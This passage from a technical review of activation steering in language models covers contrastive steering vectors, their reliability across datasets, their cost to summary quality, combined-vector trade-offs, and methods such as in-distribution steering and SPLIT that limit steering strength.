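When B is the answer that shows the behaviour, the difference is b − a + 2c. If each letter marks that answer in half of the pairs, the letter terms cancel and the average is 2c, the part for the behaviour. In the grid, upper trips always pass through the top row and end with a step down, so these features cannot be balanced out in the same way.

Although c comes from the letter, after the choice, adding it earlier will change the choice if the network uses the same direction when it predicts the letter. The letter follows the question and both options, so at that point the network can represent what the chosen option means. Panickssery and colleagues found that the model usually goes on to justify whichever letter they gave it, even when it would normally disagree. Its state at the letter may therefore include something like "this speaker agrees with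 the user", which helps predict the rest of the answer. The network plausibly reuses this direction to predict the letter, because a general concept such as agreement occurs in many texts, both before and after a choice.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) took the vector from the answer token but added it at the last token before the answer. For each question, they measured the score of the wanted answer minus the score of the other answer at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. Across 40 datasets, many vectors had positive average slopes, so information from after the choice can influence it.

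Steering's effect is unreliable and depends partly on the answer letter. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, and the questions about short-term reward split into two clusters. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters when they built the vectors, so the sum above is too simple. A vector can have no average letter component and still work better when the wanted answer is B.

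Poupart and colleagues limit their argument to feed-forward policies. These results support a limit because language models offer better conditions for a contrast taken after the choice, not because transformers can look back at earlier tokens. Experimenters can balance the pairs, and the network has learned concepts that apply to many questions.

### The cost in written summaries

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for a model to write badly, so Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers built a contrastive vector for each property from 100 pairs of texts and usually tested each setting on 250 documents.

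The table below gives averages for the smallest Llama model on news articles. The last two columns show results without steering, from prompts that discouraged or encouraged the property. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1. For complexity, the positive direction is towards simpler language, and simpler text scores lower.

| Property | Strength −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Discouraging prompt | Encouraging prompt |
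|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Complexity | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 | 7.19 | 5.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Steering at strength 1 had about the same effect as an encouraging prompt, and strength 2 had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment. The simplicity vector worked less well at strength 2 than at strength 1, and the spread of its scores doubled. In larger models, prompting was about as effective as steering and had a negligible effect on quality.

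Braun and colleagues measured quality in several ways. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and another score counts distinct pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE measures the overlap in wording with a reference summary, and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning. In Llama 8B, ROUGE and BERTScore were stable for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell outside that range. With the toxicity vector, both fell sharply at strengths above 1. Strengths above 2 or below −2 substantially reduced quality in every model, though less in larger models.

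As steering grew stronger, models first invented facts that suited the vector, such as good news that was not in the article, and then repeated words associated with the property. They invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability, perhaps because a gloomy article contains little cheerful material to report. A cheerful summary of such an article is not as good an answer as a neutral one.

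The quality scores can miss the first stage, because one invented sentence may hardly change a summary's overlap with its reference. Braun and colleagues found the invented sentences by reading examples and don't report how often they occur, so a ROUGE score that stays stable up to 1.5 doesn't show that the summaries were accurate. ROUGE can also fall even when quality doesn't, since a summary in simpler words shares fewer words with a technical reference.

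Combining steering with a matching prompt reduced the steering strength needed to shift sentiment. In Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 in either direction plus the prompt moved average sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At high strengths, the combination also damaged the text, sometimes more than steering alone did.

### Writing preferences and combined vectors

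Some preferences are harder to steer than sentiment. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 vectors for traits such as formal tone, rhyme and emoji in two models with seven and eight billion parameters. For each trait, they chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or above. A language model assigned both scores. The coherence threshold is the same kind of constraint as Tcheng and Zhu's minimum success rate for robots.

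Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and formal or informal tone were among the easiest traits to steer in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works better for traits that affect the whole text. A fixed vector makes the same change at every token, but rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. Some outputs were incoherent despite the coherence limit, possibly because the search used only five questions per setting.

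Many vectors also had different effects when the models wrote emails or summaries instead of answering short questions. The effects of the vectors for second-person narration and section headers were much weaker, while the effect of the tweet-style vector was stronger. Each setting used a different judge and scale, which may account for part of the difference.

Combining two vectors weakened both traits. The next table gives average trait and coherence scores for four ways of combining them.

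| Method | Qwen trait | Qwen coherence | Llama trait | Llama coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Combining vectors lowered the average trait score by 16 to 30 points compared with using each vector alone. Adding the vectors makes the total edit larger, which can disrupt the text. Averaging two vectors keeps the edit small but halves the strength of each. The equal-length method used the same overall strength however many vectors it combined, so each of four vectors had half the strength it would have in a pair. This probably explains why coherence rose and the traits weakened as Subbiah and colleagues added more traits. With four traits, most methods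 no longer produced the requested style.

### Limiting the strength

One way to protect text quality is to choose the steering strength separately at each token. Braun and colleagues tried a simple version that turns the vector off when the activation is already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control over it.

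In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) calculate the largest steering strength that keeps the activation within its normal range. They separate prompts on which a model naturally shows the behaviour from prompts on which it doesn't, and build the vector from the difference between the two groups' activations at the last prompt token. These activations precede the model's choice, but the difference isn't zero because the two groups contain different prompts, as with the different boards in Sokoban.

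The method summarises the activations with fewer numbers and measures how far a new activation is from the positive examples, relative to their spread. The normal range extends to the distance that contains 95% of those examples. If, in one dimension, this range is 6 to 14 and the vector has a length of 3, an activation of 5 receives a strength of 3 and an activation of 13 receives a strength of 1/3, so both move to 14. The method thus moves activations to the far edge of the normal range rather than its centre.

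Across six models and seven datasets, Vogels and colleagues' method had an average steering score of 0.38, compared with 0.15 for CAA at strength 1 and 0.20 at strength 1.5 (higher is better). They also report that it gave the best compromise between steering and perplexity among the methods they compared. But normal activations did not guarantee good answers. On MMLU, the method scored −0.49 with Qwen 7B, compared with 0.07 for CAA at strength 1. The limit is also based on activations at the ends of prompts, and normal activations in the middle of an answer may be different.

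Xu and colleagues instead try to protect quality when they train the vector. With L₊ and L₋ as the negative logarithms of the two answers' probabilities, their method, SPLIT, minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ × max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers likely. The last term raises the preference for A₊ until it reaches θ, and the other constants set the balance between the terms. Of the methods in this section, SPLIT comes closest to building equal treatment of the two answers into the steering. Subbiah and colleagues set a minimum coherence score, Vogels and colleagues restrict the activations, and the CAA and summary experiments only measure quality afterwards. None of them checks that the two kinds of answer were equally good before steering.

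On a test that combined ratings for the wanted concept, instruction following and fluency, SPLIT raised Gemma 9B's score from 0.50 to 1.65 out of 2, while a contrastive vector reached 1.06. Most of SPLIT's advantage over the contrastive vector seems to come from training the vector, since RePS, an earlier training method, reached 1.56. On Qwen 7B, SPLIT and RePS were almost tied, at 1.65 and 1.64.
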